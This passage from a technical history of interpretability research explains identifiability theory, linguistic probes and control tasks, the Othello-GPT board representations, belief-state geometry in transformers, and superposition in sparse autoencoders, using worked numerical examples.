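Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, restored uniqueness by assuming that each image comes with a second observation, u, such as a class label, the time or the preceding data. The factors' distributions must change with u, but u doesn't have to reveal any factor's value.

Suppose the drawings come in numbered batches. In batch A, horizontal position has a variance of 4 and vertical position a variance of 1, and in batch B the variances are swapped. Both positions are Gaussian and independent within each batch. If an analyst rotates the axes by 45 degrees, the covariance of the two new coordinates is 1.5 in batch A and −1.5 in batch B. These cancel when the batches are pooled, so the false factors look uncorrelated to anyone who ignores the batch numbers, even though they are dependent within each batch.

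The theorem covers nonlinear mixing, and each of its main assumptions contributes something different:

| Assumption | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Different factor values always produce different images, apart from noise | The images contain enough information to recover the factors |
| The factors are independent once u is known | False factors that are dependent within a batch are ruled out |
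| The distributions change with u in enough different ways | Suitably transformed, the factors are unique up to a linear mixture |
| More changes than the average of each factor | The mixture reduces to a reordering, with each factor on its own, possibly distorted, scale |

The theorem requires at least nk + 1 suitable values of u, where n is the number of factors and k is the number of adjustable properties in each factor's distribution. With four factors (the two positions, size and angle) and two adjustable properties (mean and variance), the minimum is nine batches.

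The last assumption matters because, if the factors are Gaussian with all variances equal and the batches differ only in their average positions, the rotated coordinates remain independent in every batch and the rotation problem returns.

Khemakhem and colleagues tested their method, iVAE, on artificial data with five factors and 40 segments of 1,000 samples. They matched each recovered factor with the true factor it correlated with most strongly and averaged the correlations. iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a related method failed to recover the factors.

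The drawn shapes do not meet the first assumption. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so no method can recover its angle from the image. The β-VAE's two angle units reflected this, going through one cycle per full turn for hearts, two for ovals and four for squares. The theorem also does not cover black-and-white pixels. Khemakhem and colleagues originally claimed it extended to discrete data, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments still suggest that recovery is possible.

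### Change over time

Time can serve as the auxiliary variable u. In a film of a moving shape, u can be the time segment or the previous frames. If the factors vary independently given u, and in sufficiently different ways, the analyst can recover each one separately without labels.

Observing the factors over time does not help identify them if they change in the same way. If horizontal and vertical position both drift by independent Gaussian steps of equal size, so do the two diagonal coordinates, and nothing in the film distinguishes the two descriptions. If the shape instead alternates between periods of mostly sideways and mostly vertical movement, the horizontal and vertical step sizes change separately, and the correct axes can be identified.

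An earlier method trained a network to tell which time segment a sample came from, on the assumption that this required separating the factors. Khemakhem and colleagues showed that this can fail when the average of one observed variable differs greatly between segments. The network could then classify the samples from that variable alone, and it left the factors mixed. The iVAE avoided this failure because it has to model all the data.

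### Paired views

In contrastive learning, a network receives two related views of each example, such as two crops of a photograph. It learns to give them similar codes and to keep unrelated examples apart. Becker and Hinton's depth modules also learned from agreement between related inputs. The usual loss for an encoder f is

−log [ e^(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) / (e^(f(x)·f(x′)/τ) + Σ e^(f(x)·f(x⁻)/τ)) ]

where x and x′ are the two views, the sum runs over unrelated examples x⁻, and τ (tau) sets how sharply the loss distinguishes similar codes from dissimilar ones. Each code has a fixed length, so it is a point on a sphere.

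In *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021) worked out what the best possible encoder computes. They assumed that the true factors are spread evenly over a sphere, that the second view's factors cluster around the first view's equally in all directions, and that different factor values give different images. With unlimited unrelated examples, the loss then measures how well the similarities between codes match the probabilities of the true pairs. At the minimum they match exactly, so the encoder preserves the angles between any two sets of factor values. Only rotations and reflections of a sphere do this, so the network recovers the factors up to a rotation or reflection. Each factor can therefore be read as a weighted sum of units, though a single unit may combine several factors.

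Removing the rotation requires an assumption about how the two views differ. Suppose the factors fill a box and a pair becomes less likely as the sum of the absolute changes in its factors grows. A horizontal move of length 1 has a sum of 1, while a diagonal move of the same length changes both coordinates by 0.71 and has a sum of 1.41. Moves along the true axes are therefore more common than diagonal moves of the same length. If the training loss measures distance the same way, the factors are unique except for their order and sign.

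In both cases, the loss has to match the process that generated the pairs, and researchers rarely know that process. Zimmermann and colleagues found that recovery still worked in experiments that severely violated some of their assumptions. They also recovered the built-in factors of rendered three-dimensional objects with shadows and changing light. However, ordinary contrastive training creates some of its pairs artificially, so the designer's choices affect what the network can learn. If the second view always had a new random size, training would not encourage the network to encode size.

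### Interventions

The preceding methods assume that the factors do not influence each other, at least once u is known. But if the drawings show objects on a floor, shapes lower in the picture are closer and therefore larger. Causal representation learning tries to recover such factors and the influences between them. It often relies on interventions, changes an experimenter makes to the process that generates the data.

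One button might give the shape a random size regardless of its height, and another might give it a random height. The first button leaves the distribution of heights unchanged. The second also affects size, but not the rule that links size to height. With mixed factors, such as height plus size and height minus size, each button would generally disturb both. If each intervention changes the mechanism behind only one factor, and there are enough different interventions, an analyst can search for the factors that make every intervention look as simple as possible. The analyst only needs to know which button produced which images, so the button acts as the observed variable u.

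*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) models biological cells under the assumption that only a few mechanisms change at a time. Researchers can intervene on cells in a laboratory, but they cannot intervene on the factors that produced an existing collection of photographs or web pages.

### When supervised networks recover the factors

Labels can also make the factors recoverable when they do not name them. Zhou and Klindt studied networks that learn to classify examples. They assumed that the probability of each class y depends on the true factors z through

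p(y|z) = softmax(W*z)

where W* is a table with one row of weights per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The network computes hidden activations h(z) and predicts softmax(Uh(z)), where U contains its output weights. If it predicts the true probabilities perfectly, the logarithm of the ratio between any two classes' probabilities must also be right:

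(u₁ − u₂)·h(z) = (w₁ − w₂)·z

Here u₁ and u₂ are the output weights for the two classes, and w₁ and w₂ are the corresponding rows of W*. The right side is a weighted sum of the factors, so the left side is too. With enough varied classes, these equations imply that the part of the hidden layer that affects the output is linear in the factors.

The network needs as many hidden units as there are independent combinations of factors that the classes depend on. If the classes of the drawn shapes depended on position and size but not angle, three units would be enough, and the network might not represent angle at all. For a similar reason, the family-tree network had no person unit for sex. With too few units, a linear encoder is generally not optimal, and the best network distorts the factors. In an experiment with eight relevant dimensions, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one with two, four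 or six units but had no advantage with eight or ten.

Even when factors can be recovered linearly, each unit may mix several of them. Zhou and Klindt prove that this mixing disappears if the factors and activations cannot be negative, there are as many units as factors, and the network minimizes its average squared activation (its energy) at a fixed level of variation within classes. They also assume that the factors are independent within each class and follow exponential distributions, in which small values are common.

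If two independent factors z₁ and z₂ each have mean 1 and variance 1, the average square of each is its variance plus its squared mean, or 2, so two separate units use an energy of 4. The mixed units (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 have energies of 3 and 1, which give the same total. But the theorem requires units that are never negative, and the second mixed unit is negative whenever z₂ exceeds z₁. Replacing that unit with z₁ would raise the total to 5. Among units that cannot be negative, mixing always increases energy because the factors' means add.

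A layer with fewer units than factors cannot give each factor its own unit, but the factors can still be recoverable if only a few are active at once. Suppose a layer of two units represents three factors by the directions of the patterns in the sparse coding example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). If only one factor is active at a time, the direction of the activity identifies it. If two can be active, the pattern (1, 1) could come from the first two factors together or from the third alone. The general condition for recovery is that no two permitted sparse combinations produce the same pattern.

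Zhou and Klindt tested this with 16 factors and eight units. A linear probe explained only about half the variance in the factors, while a sparse search that was given the mixture recovered them almost perfectly. A method that also had to learn the mixture reached an average correlation of about 0.86 when one factor was active at a time, and did worse with two or three. The answer was hard to find even though it was unique. Researchers using sparse autoencoders face the same problem without knowing the true factors.

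### How well the assumptions hold

In Zhou and Klindt's experiments on artificial data, some conditions seemed to matter more than others. Even when the theorem's assumptions held, training did not always reach the predicted solution. Within a million updates, only three of ten networks trained without weight decay matched units to factors with an average correlation of at least 0.9, compared with all ten networks trained with the strongest weight decay tested.

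With that weight decay, moderate dependence between the factors did little harm. The average correlation was 0.97 even when the hidden units could be negative, so non-negative units are not always necessary in practice, although they are part of a sufficient set of conditions. Negative factors did much more harm, lowering the correlation from 0.99 to 0.77 when each factor had a one in ten chance of changing sign. Many natural factors, such as a shape's displacement to the left or right of centre, can be positive or negative.

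Real data also contain correlated factors. In photographs of celebrities, one of the β-VAE's units ranged from older men to younger women, combining age and sex, which people would name separately. The two may well be correlated in such photographs, and if so, we would expect a method that looks for independent factors to combine them.

With real data, researchers usually have to rely on indirect tests. Khemakhem and colleagues applied iVAE to scans of brain activity to infer which parts of the hippocampal region influence each other, then compared the results with known anatomy. Two of the inferred connections were anatomically wrong, but both corresponded to indirect influences. The errors made by the older time-segment method could not be explained this way. The evidence that iVAE separated the signals better is modest, because anatomy shows which connections are possible but not the values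 of the hidden factors.

Zhou and Klindt tested a different prediction, that if two networks both isolate the true factors, a unit that clearly represents one factor in the first network should have a counterpart in the second. They scored how interpretable each unit was and found its highest correlation with any unit in the other network. Among four image-recognition networks, more interpretable units had closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons. The relationship was weaker among three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70m and TinyLlama.

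These results fit the theory, but they do not confirm that the units represent the factors behind the data. A unit that responds to something simple and common, such as a colour, would be easy to interpret and likely to appear in many networks even if no sparse generative model had produced the images. Zhou and Klindt consider the assumption that such a model exists the largest gap between their theory and real data, and suspect that no amount of data could show whether it is true. They also compared 58 neurons in one macaque's visual cortex with 110 in another's. The correlation between a neuron's interpretability and the closeness of its best match in the other animal was 0.16 in one direction and 0.14 in the other, and neither was statistically significant.

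## Looking for known factors in networks trained to predict, 2013 to 2026

A researcher can name one factor behind a large collection of text, such as a word's part of speech, and check whether a network represents it, even though nobody can list all the factors. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways of studying a network: starting with its components and working out their roles, as Hinton did with the family-tree units, or starting with a role and looking for the component that fills it. Researchers moved towards the second way during the 2010s, mostly with networks trained to predict text.

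### Word vectors

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues examined the vectors that such networks learn for words. Each word had its own input unit, as each person did in the family-tree network, and the weights from that unit formed the word's vector. Pairs of words with the same relation often differed by roughly the same vector. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gave a point close to "queen", as if gender were a direction in the space. The general idea that networks represent features as directions is now called the linear representation hypothesis.

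The usual test of an analogy finds the word closest to king − man + woman, excluding those three words. A network can pass this test without a consistent direction for gender. Suppose "king" is at (10, 2), "queen" at (10, 1), "man" at (2, 5) and "woman" at (2.5, 5). Then king − man + woman is (10.5, 2), and if no other word is nearby, the closest is "queen". The network passes only because "queen" was already close to "king", even though the step from "man" to "woman" is at right angles to the step from "king" to "queen".

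Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, separately measured two regularities that the standard analogy test mixes together. The first is that if all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the differences France − London and China − Ottawa point roughly the same way, although neither pair matches. The second, stronger regularity is that correctly matched pairs, such as France and Paris or China and Beijing, have more consistent differences than mismatched ones. Fournier and colleagues concluded that the test is flawed but that several popular sets of word vectors do encode linguistic regularities.

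A direction computed from known pairs of male and female words makes gender decodable but not aligned, because finding it takes labels.

### A unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a factor, sentiment, that did have its own unit. They trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network received the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable in the training data.

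Radford and colleagues then trained a classifier on the network's activations, using labelled reviews and a penalty that favours using few units. One unit stood out, and a simple threshold on it distinguished positive from negative film reviews from the website IMDB with 92.30 per cent accuracy. A classifier that could use all 4,096 units reached 92.88 per cent.

They took this as a sign that the unit held almost all the network's information about sentiment, but the comparison shows only that the other units add little to it. Those units might carry the same information in a more scattered form, which one could check by removing the sentiment unit and training a new classifier on the rest. The results also come from a single network, so another training run might not produce such a unit.

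Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text. At +1, the network produced positive reviews, including one that began "Best hammock ever!" At −1, it produced complaints, though some also contained praise. Changing the unit changed the output in the expected direction, which is evidence that the network uses the unit.

### Probes for grammar

Most factors are not so easy to find in single units. *Understanding AI from the Inside* dates the height of research with probes to 2016 to 2019, when researchers tested network activations for word classes, sentence length and many other properties. A linear probe for parts of speech computes

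p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the list of activations for one word in its sentence, A has a row of weights for each part of speech, and b is a list of constants. The network's own weights stay fixed. Only A and b change during training, and the researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

A sentence's grammar also has a structure that labels on single words do not capture. In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on. In "Yesterday she slept soundly", the other three words all depend on "slept". They are one link away from it and two links from each other. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a network's activations contain such distances. Their probe learns a table of weights B for which

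‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² ≈ number of links between words i and j

The same B has to work for every pair of words in every sentence.

Squaring the distances makes it possible to fit a branching tree. If "slept" is at (0, 0, 0) and the other words are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), every squared distance is correct. Unsquared distances could not all be correct, because two words that are each one unit from "slept" can be two units apart only if they are on opposite sides of it, and three words cannot all be opposite one another.

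Hewitt and Manning applied the probe to ELMo, a recurrent language model, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. They used the predicted distances to reconstruct each tree and counted the correct links, ignoring their direction:

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| The same vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8% |
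| ELMo's first trained recurrent layer | 77.0% |
| Layer 15 of the larger BERT model | 82.5% |

Elman's work on word prediction lacked a comparison with an untrained layer. The untrained layer here mixes information from neighbouring words as the trained layer does, but its weights are random, so the gap between 59.8 and 77.0 per cent is due to training. Allowing B more than 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve the results further, so the probe needed only a small part of the space.

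### When the probe learns the task

A high score can reflect what the probe has learned instead of what the network represents. Bullinaria had run into this problem when a single direction perfectly separated words he had assigned to groups at random. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) made random labels a standard check.

Their control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. "Love" might always be tagged as a preposition. The grammar of the sentence is no help here, so the probe has to memorize the tag of each word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are the results for ELMo's first recurrent layer, in per cent:

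| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gains 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so its high accuracy on parts of speech is weak evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 against 97.2 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4. The first layer may have scored better only because the word itself is easier to identify from that layer.

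Other researchers questioned the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure (2020)* objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorization, quite unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting (2022)* tested a method that gives the task to a language model through a prompt. This method scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but a different test had ranked it the most selective. The paper attributes the contradiction to the assumption that success on random labels comes entirely from the probe.

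Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that a factor can be decoded. Later layers may not use it, just as the school network's output did not depend on numerical ability. To test whether a network uses a factor, an experimenter has to know how the output should change with that factor, which is difficult with ordinary text but easy with a board game.

### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer on Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network received games as lists of moves, such as "A4", and learned to predict the next move. It received no rules and no pictures of the board. The arrangement of discs is therefore a hidden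 factor, but a short program can calculate it exactly.

After the network had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. Memorization cannot explain this, because Li and colleagues trained another network without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, and its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent.

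They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about at least 20.4 per cent of squares, while probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7 per cent. On an untrained network, the same kind of hidden-layer probe was wrong about at least 25.4 per cent of squares, so the probe could not work out the board from just any record of the moves.

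To test whether the network used its representation of the board, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc. They repeated this at several successive layers, because later layers could otherwise restore the original board from information that the edit had not changed. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting missing and illegal moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The average was 0.06 for boards that no legal game could produce, which the network had never encountered in training.

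The results varied with the training data. A second network, trained on about 112,000 games mostly between skilled players, predicted illegal moves 5.17 per cent of the time, and probes with a hidden layer misclassified at least 9.4 per cent of board squares. The two sets of games differed in size and style of play, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Mine and yours

Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong factor. The network primarily represents discs as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. Linear probes for mine, yours and empty correctly classified up to 99.6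 per cent of squares, whereas linear probes for black, white and empty peaked at 75.0 per cent.

A small example shows why the choice matters. Let m be 1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when m and t are equal, at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white when they differ, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The black points and the white points both average (0, 0), so no weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white. For the same reason, size could not be read linearly from one of the codes in the 4-2-4 encoder.

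A probe with a hidden layer can combine m and t, and Li's probes probably did this. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, warns that a nonlinear probe may itself compute the board. The warning seems partly right here, because the network had already computed the board but the probe converted it into black and white.

Describing the board in terms of black and white or of mine and yours gives the same information if you know whose turn it is, so the games alone cannot determine which description is correct. But the rules are simpler in terms of mine and yours, because the same rule for legal moves applies to both players. A researcher who had tried only linear probes for black and white might have concluded that the network had no usable representation of the board.

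Nanda and colleagues also found a much simpler way to edit the network's representation of the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added a multiple of the "mine" direction for that square to the activations at each layer. This reduced the average number of errors in the predicted moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. The directions that decode the board therefore also control the predicted moves.

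The network may have more than one way to find a legal move. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler clues are enough when few squares remain, since almost any empty square may then be legal. Yet editing the network's representation of the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with an average of 0.112 errors. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT (2025)* says the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves, which fits early positions better than late ones. It also reports that later work found linear codes for the board in transformers with just one layer and one attention head, the part that gathers information from earlier moves.

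### Beliefs about a hidden state

The moves of an Othello game determine the board completely. Usually, though, observations leave some doubt about their hidden causes, and a predictor can at best assign probabilities to them. Researchers have studied this case with hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol, or token, at each step. These processes resemble the grammars on which Servan-Schreiber and colleagues trained recurrent networks, except that the tokens need not reveal the current state.

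Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, use a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens. With their settings, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2.

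An ideal observer who knows these rules but cannot observe the state starts with a probability of one third for each state. The observer's beliefs then change as follows:

| Tokens so far | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0, 0 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0, 1 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

These three numbers are all the observer needs from the past to predict the future as well as possible. They add up to 1, so each belief is a point in a triangle, which has two dimensions. The beliefs for all possible token sequences form a fractal in the triangle.

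In 2024 Adam Shai and four coworkers first reported that this pattern emerges in the activations of transformers trained only to predict the next token. The later paper describes the result as a match between two geometries, in which sequences that give an ideal observer similar beliefs also produce similar activations. The observer's belief can be decoded from such a network, but the hidden state itself remains uncertain, even to that observer.

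### Joint and factored codes

The 2026 paper asks what happens when several hidden processes run at once. Suppose there are two factors with two states each, A and B. The observer gives the first factor a probability of 0.8 of being in state A, and the second a probability of 0.6. There are two ways to represent this:

- A joint code holds the probabilities of the four combinations AA, AB, BA and BB, here 0.48, 0.32, 0.12 and 0.08. They add up to 1, so the code needs three dimensions.
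- A factored code holds only 0.8 and 0.6, in two dimensions. Multiplying the separate probabilities gives back the other four numbers.

For factors with d₁, d₂, … hidden dimensions, a joint code needs d₁ × d₂ × … − 1 dimensions, while a factored code needs (d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + …. For ten factors with three states each, the joint code needs 59,048 dimensions and the factored code needs 20.

The factored code keeps all the information only if the factors are independent given the tokens so far. If the tokens show that the two factors are in the same state, but give no hint whether it is A or B, then AA and BB each have a probability of 0.5. The factored code records only that each factor has a 0.5 probability of being in either state, and multiplying these probabilities wrongly gives 0.25 for each of the four combinations.

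Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five factors, three of them Mess3 processes and two Bloch Walk processes. Bloch Walk processes also have three hidden dimensions but cannot be reduced to a finite set of states. At each step, every factor emits a sub-token, and each of the 432 possible combinations has its own number. The network receives only this number, with no indication that it represents five separate sub-tokens.

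A linear regression from the activations accurately recovered the belief about each factor, but this would be possible with either a joint or a factored code. The number of dimensions distinguishes the two, since a joint code for the five factors varies in 242 dimensions and a factored code in 10. Before training, about 100 principal components were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in the activations. After training, 11 were enough, close to the 10 expected for a factored code and far from the roughly 135 expected for a joint code. The main network had only 120 dimensions per layer, too few for a complete joint code, but a network with 480 per layer also learned the factored code.

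Shai and colleagues located the factors by varying one factor's sub-tokens while holding the other four fixed, then finding the principal components of the resulting changes. Each factor mostly occupied its own plane, approximately at right angles to the others. The separation was not exact, because the dimensions counted for each factor added up to 14, while all five together occupied 12. The factors were already separated in the vectors for individual tokens, before any layer had processed them.

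The form of the output may favour this solution. When the factors are independent, a whole token's probability is the product of five sub-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each factor. A transformer scores each possible token with a weighted sum of activations, so it can add contributions from separate planes.

### When the factors are not independent

In a second experiment, the factors formed a chain in which each factor's behaviour depended on the sub-tokens of those before it. Because the token reveals these influences, the observer can still keep a separate belief about each factor. The network again learned a code with about 10 dimensions.

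Shai and colleagues then broke this condition by replacing some tokens at random. This noise links the factors because each token is either clean, and informative about both factors, or random, and informative about neither. Suppose that two independent factors are each equally likely to be in state A or B, that a clean token reveals both states, and that half of all tokens are random. If a token indicates AA, the observer should give AA a probability of 0.625 and each of the other three combinations 0.125. Each factor then has a 0.75 probability of being in A. If the factors were still independent, the probability of AA would be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56, rather than 0.625.

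Within a few hundred training steps, the networks settled on about 10 dimensions at every noise level tested, up to 50 per cent. They stayed there when there was little noise, but with more noise they gradually added dimensions and improved their predictions. Training therefore produced the factored code first even when it was less accurate, much as Saxe's linear networks learned strong, broad distinctions before weaker ones. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency. A small one needed about 10 dimensions, and one twice as wide needed about 16.

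Shai and colleagues present their work as a reason for the optimism about representations that Kumar and colleagues had questioned. Their results are good evidence that ordinary training can produce an orderly code under favourable conditions. They built the data from a few separate processes and trained the network on many combinations of them, whereas Kumar's trained network had only a single skull to learn from.

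In each of these processes, the belief about a factor and the probabilities of its next sub-token determine each other, so the experiments cannot distinguish a network that represents hidden states from one that represents only what each factor will emit next. Experiments could distinguish them by using processes with states that differ only in their later consequences, as nodes 1 and 3 do in the grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues used.

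Of the four standards, the beliefs meet decodability. The procedure that located each factor's plane relied on knowing the sub-tokens, so it does not establish alignment. Shai and colleagues say that finding such planes without supervision will require new tools. Their main evidence is also geometric and does not include edits like those that changed the Othello network's moves. They consider it plausible that larger models also factor their representations, because a joint code for everything in the training data could never fit in the model.

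### Probes and interventions in language models

Nobody knows the hidden process in large language models exactly, so researchers have to test narrower claims. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, from November 2026, combines probes with an intervention called patching in two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching copies a hidden state from the model's step-by-step reasoning into another run. Some copied states enable the model to recover the right answer, and the probes learn to predict which ones will.

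States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting only a state's position. To rule this out, the researchers adapted Hewitt and Liang's control. They shuffled the success and failure labels among states at the same position and trained new probes on the shuffled labels. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a successful state above a failed one. All 50 real probes they examined in the main layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen on a scale from 0 to 1.

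The probes therefore detect something about the states beyond their position, and this predicts what happens when a state is used. But "will succeed" labels an outcome, and the scores do not show which property of the state produces that outcome.

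## Sparse autoencoders and the search for a model's own features, 2022 to 2026

A probe can find only factors that a researcher has thought to label. To find the others, researchers need a way to divide a network's activity into meaningful parts without labels. The network's individual units usually can't serve as these parts, because few units in large language models have one clear meaning, unlike the sentiment unit of 2017.

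One unit in the image-recognition network Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Interpretability researchers call such units polysemantic. Neuroscientists usually call this property mixed selectivity, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022).

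Rotation alone does not explain why these units represent mixtures of factors. In a linear network the axes are arbitrary, so a unit may represent any mixture. But many layers of a language model apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately, often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Rotating the activations of such a layer would change what the network computes, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with units, though often they do not.

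In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks store more features than a layer has dimensions by using directions that overlap. They called this superposition. They found "feature" hard to define, and used the working definition of a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a unit.

### Three features in two dimensions

Their toy model compresses a list of features x into a smaller hidden layer h and tries to restore it:

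h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the squared error, with more weight on the more important features. The model is the linear autoencoder that Baldi and Hornik analysed, except that it has a ReLU at the output and uses the same weights in both directions. Without the ReLU, it keeps only the most important features, as many as it has hidden units.

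Suppose there are three equally important features and two hidden units. The model can place the features' directions 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The product of any two directions is −0.5, so each active feature subtracts half its value from the model's estimate of the other two. This is interference. With b = 0 and active features equal to 1, the model gives these results:

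| Active features | Hidden units | Before the ReLU | Output | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 3 |

The ReLU removes the interference when only one feature is active, but not when two or three are, so whether superposition helps depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average error with superposition is 1.5p²(1 + p). The model could instead give two features a unit each and always output the average value of the third, for an average error of p(1 − p). When features are active 5 per cent of the time, the error is 0.004 with superposition and 0.048 without it, about twelve times as large. The two errors are equal at p = 1/3, and at p = 1/2 the error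 with superposition is more than twice the error without it.

In this example, each feature has its own direction in the space of the two hidden units, but neither unit represents a single feature. The first unit goes up for feature 1 and down for the other two, and the second separates feature 2 from feature 3.

The ReLU cannot remove positive interference by itself. If two directions had a dot product of 0.71, one active feature would make the other appear at 0.71, and the model would need a negative bias b to suppress it. This favours directions that point away from each other.

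Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ (Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, Ŵᵢ is the same direction scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including i. For each feature in the triangle, the share is 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25) = 2/3, so the three features together fill the two dimensions. In models trained with 400 features and 30 hidden units, the shares clustered at a few fractions. Many features shared a dimension with one feature pointing in exactly the opposite direction (1/2), and others formed triangles (2/3), tetrahedra (3/4) or pentagons (2/5).

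Elhage and colleagues suspected that this geometry was partly peculiar to the toy model, but they were more confident that superposition itself occurs in real networks. Their experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition when the data consist of many sparse features. The experiments cannot establish that language models receive such data, because the researchers built the features into the data themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* still classes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

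Units can also become polysemantic for another reason, which Bricken and colleagues illustrate with a single unit that is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each determines a different next word. If the unit comes on only for A, the network predicts perfectly after A but must otherwise give three words equal probability, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it comes on for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training therefore favours the unit with two meanings. The team met this problem when it tried to prevent superposition by forcing a network's activations to be sparse. The units remained hard to interpret even when only one could be active at a time.

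### What the PDP chapter had already said

Much of this vocabulary goes back to the 1986 chapter on distributed representations. The course notes *Geometry of Distributed Representations* (Bau, 2024) still use "local representation" for the idea that single neurons correspond to interpretable variables.

In the chapter's code for the position of a dot, each unit covers a large zone that overlaps many others. Hinton and colleagues called this coarse coding and showed that its accuracy is proportional to nrᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of units, r is the radius of their zones and k is the number of dimensions. For an edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Larger zones help because they make units active more often, and rarely active units waste capacity. A unit that is on half the time can carry one bit, while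 one that is on 1 per cent of the time can carry only 0.08 bits.

The chapter also states that coarse coding works only if the features present at any moment are relatively sparse, a condition on which superposition depends. If the units in a local code would already be active about half the time, coarse coding "can only make things worse". The chapter uses the word "interference" for unwanted generalization between unrelated items, and notes that patterns at right angles would prevent it.

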